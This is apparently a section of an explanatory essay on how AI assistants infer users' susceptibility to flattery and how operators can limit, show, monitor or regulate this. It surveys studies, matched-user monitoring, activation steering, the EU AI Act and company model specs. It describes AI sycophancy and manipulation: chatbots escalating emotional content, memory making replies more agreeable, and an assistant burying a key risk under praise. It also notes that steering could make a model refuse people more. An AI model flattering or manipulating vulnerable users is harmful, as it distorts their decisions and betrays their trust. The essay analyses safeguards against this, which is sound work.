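Once the assistant is in use, its operator can limit what it remembers. The best evidence on how this memory affects people over several days comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and in the control group it received no information about the user.

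Most of the planned comparisons showed no effect of personalisation. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not make people accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or report more regret about what they had shared.

Some exploratory results suggest the opposite. Personal disclosures per conversation increased faster among people whose chatbot had memory, although they did not report disclosing more. They also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take their chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

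These findings are reassuring about the average user but provide little evidence about targeting. If 2% of people are gameable, each group contained about seven of them, too few to noticeably affect its average. The chatbot was also more restrained than it would otherwise have been, because the researchers had seen it escalate the emotional content of some conversations in a pilot and changed its instructions in every group to prevent this.

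Tests by Jain and colleagues showed that memory can still make some models' replies more agreeable. A sensible limit would separate facts from judgements. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between memory, which stores what a user has said, and inference, which adds conclusions the user never stated. An operator could store "has a nut allergy" but not "needs reassurance", or withhold the profile when someone asks for a verdict on a plan. These limits would remove some useful personalisation, and the assistant may infer the same thing again from the next conversation.

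### Letting users see and correct what the assistant infers

Monteiro and colleagues also studied how people react to seeing such inferences. Their tool extracted factual observations from users' exported ChatGPT histories and used a language model to draw conclusions from them, each with a confidence score and a link to the supporting messages. In their example, the model concludes from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user may feel work pressure while ill.

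Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected, while others accepted accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who could use them.

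This is encouraging for controls like the dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimate of its user. But the study was small, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may not match what ChatGPT represents. "You respond well to flattery" is also more insulting than a guess about work pressure. Many people would presumably deny it, and a denial might switch off a safeguard they need. A display could avoid the insult by describing the reply instead, with a note such as "This answer puts encouragement first" and a button for a blunter version.

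### Monitoring and steering live replies

An operator can use the matched-user test to monitor real conversations. For each sampled conversation, the operator removes the sentence or memory that suggests susceptibility, generates a second reply, and has a judge compare it with the original. Sampling 1% of traffic adds about 1% to the cost of generating replies, plus the cost of the judge.

Random sampling is again inefficient when gameable users are rare. If they make up 2% of users, the operator needs about 10,000 random conversations to include 200 of them, but only about 740 conversations flagged by the probe in the earlier example. The operator would still need a smaller random sample to find the gameable users the probe misses. It would also need some requests with known right answers, because an assistant that flatters everyone would treat matched users the same. There seems to be no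 published trial of such a monitor on a live assistant.

An operator can steer every reply by shifting the model's activations away from the direction for "this user wants validation" while the assistant answers. Steering takes little computation, but its effects are hard to confine. In the experiments by Holmov and colleagues, the direction for a trusting user was almost parallel to the one for a user with good intentions. Steering away from trust might therefore make an assistant more candid, but also more suspicious of people and more likely to refuse them.

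### The case for keeping the representation

The main objection to erasing a susceptibility model is that an assistant has to recognise vulnerability to protect people from harm. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress and guide people towards support. The resulting update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards, according to OpenAI's own evaluations in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Distress is not the same as a weakness for flattery, but an assistant may infer both from much of the same evidence, such as a message sent at three in the morning saying that only the chatbot understands the user. Removing one estimate could therefore easily damage the other.

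Supporters of erasure can reply that most requests don't need such an estimate. An assistant can review a lease without knowing whether its user craves approval. If the capability stays in the model, the next round of feedback training may also reinforce worse uses of it.

The reply has merit, but erasure is unlikely to work well enough to justify the loss. The evidence of vulnerability is in the user's own words, and a capable model that can still read them can form the estimate again. Limiting how the assistant uses the estimate makes more sense. The assistant could respond to signs of vulnerability by being gentler, slower or more careful, but never by omitting an important fact or lowering its standard for endorsing a plan. An auditor can check this one-way rule by comparing matched users and testing whether the susceptible user received at least the same warnings.

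The rule still needs judgement. An assistant could mention the café owner's small cash reserve in its last line, after ten lines of praise, and pass a simple checklist. The judge therefore has to score how prominently the reply mentions a fact, as well as whether it mentions it at all. In some cases, like that of the bereaved user, leaving something out for now is the kinder and better reply.

### What the law and company policies require

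In 2023 Kirk and colleagues proposed that states set fixed limits on personalised models, providers add further limits, and users make choices within both. Something like this arrangement now exists, although none of the rules refers specifically to susceptibility models.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited two relevant practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision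 they would not otherwise have taken. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025), which are not binding, treat a practice as prohibited only if it meets all of these conditions. An authority doesn't have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone, since the effect is enough, but it must show a plausible causal link between the practice, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial.

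Proof that an assistant flatters susceptible users more than others would therefore not establish a breach. For the café owner, an authority would also have to show that the flattery materially distorted his decision and was reasonably likely to cost him a significant sum. Being easily flattered is not among the vulnerabilities in point (b). The guidelines exclude loneliness from that point because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could still fall under point (a). A matched-user test can supply evidence about the technique, but evidence about decisions and harm has to come from studies of people.

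Company policies go further, but they are statements of intent. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and warns against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's models should instead point out overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the user.

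Under the same document, models should use memories and past conversations carefully, without overgeneralising from them. Mowshowitz adds that they should work this information into replies silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder for users to notice and correct the assistant's assumptions about them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

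Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* directly in training Claude, though it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The January 2026 text rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. It also rejects flattery and optimising for engagement, and says people should return to Claude only because it does them good. Under one of its tests, if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that moved the café owner's cash reserve to the last line because he likes praise would fail that test.
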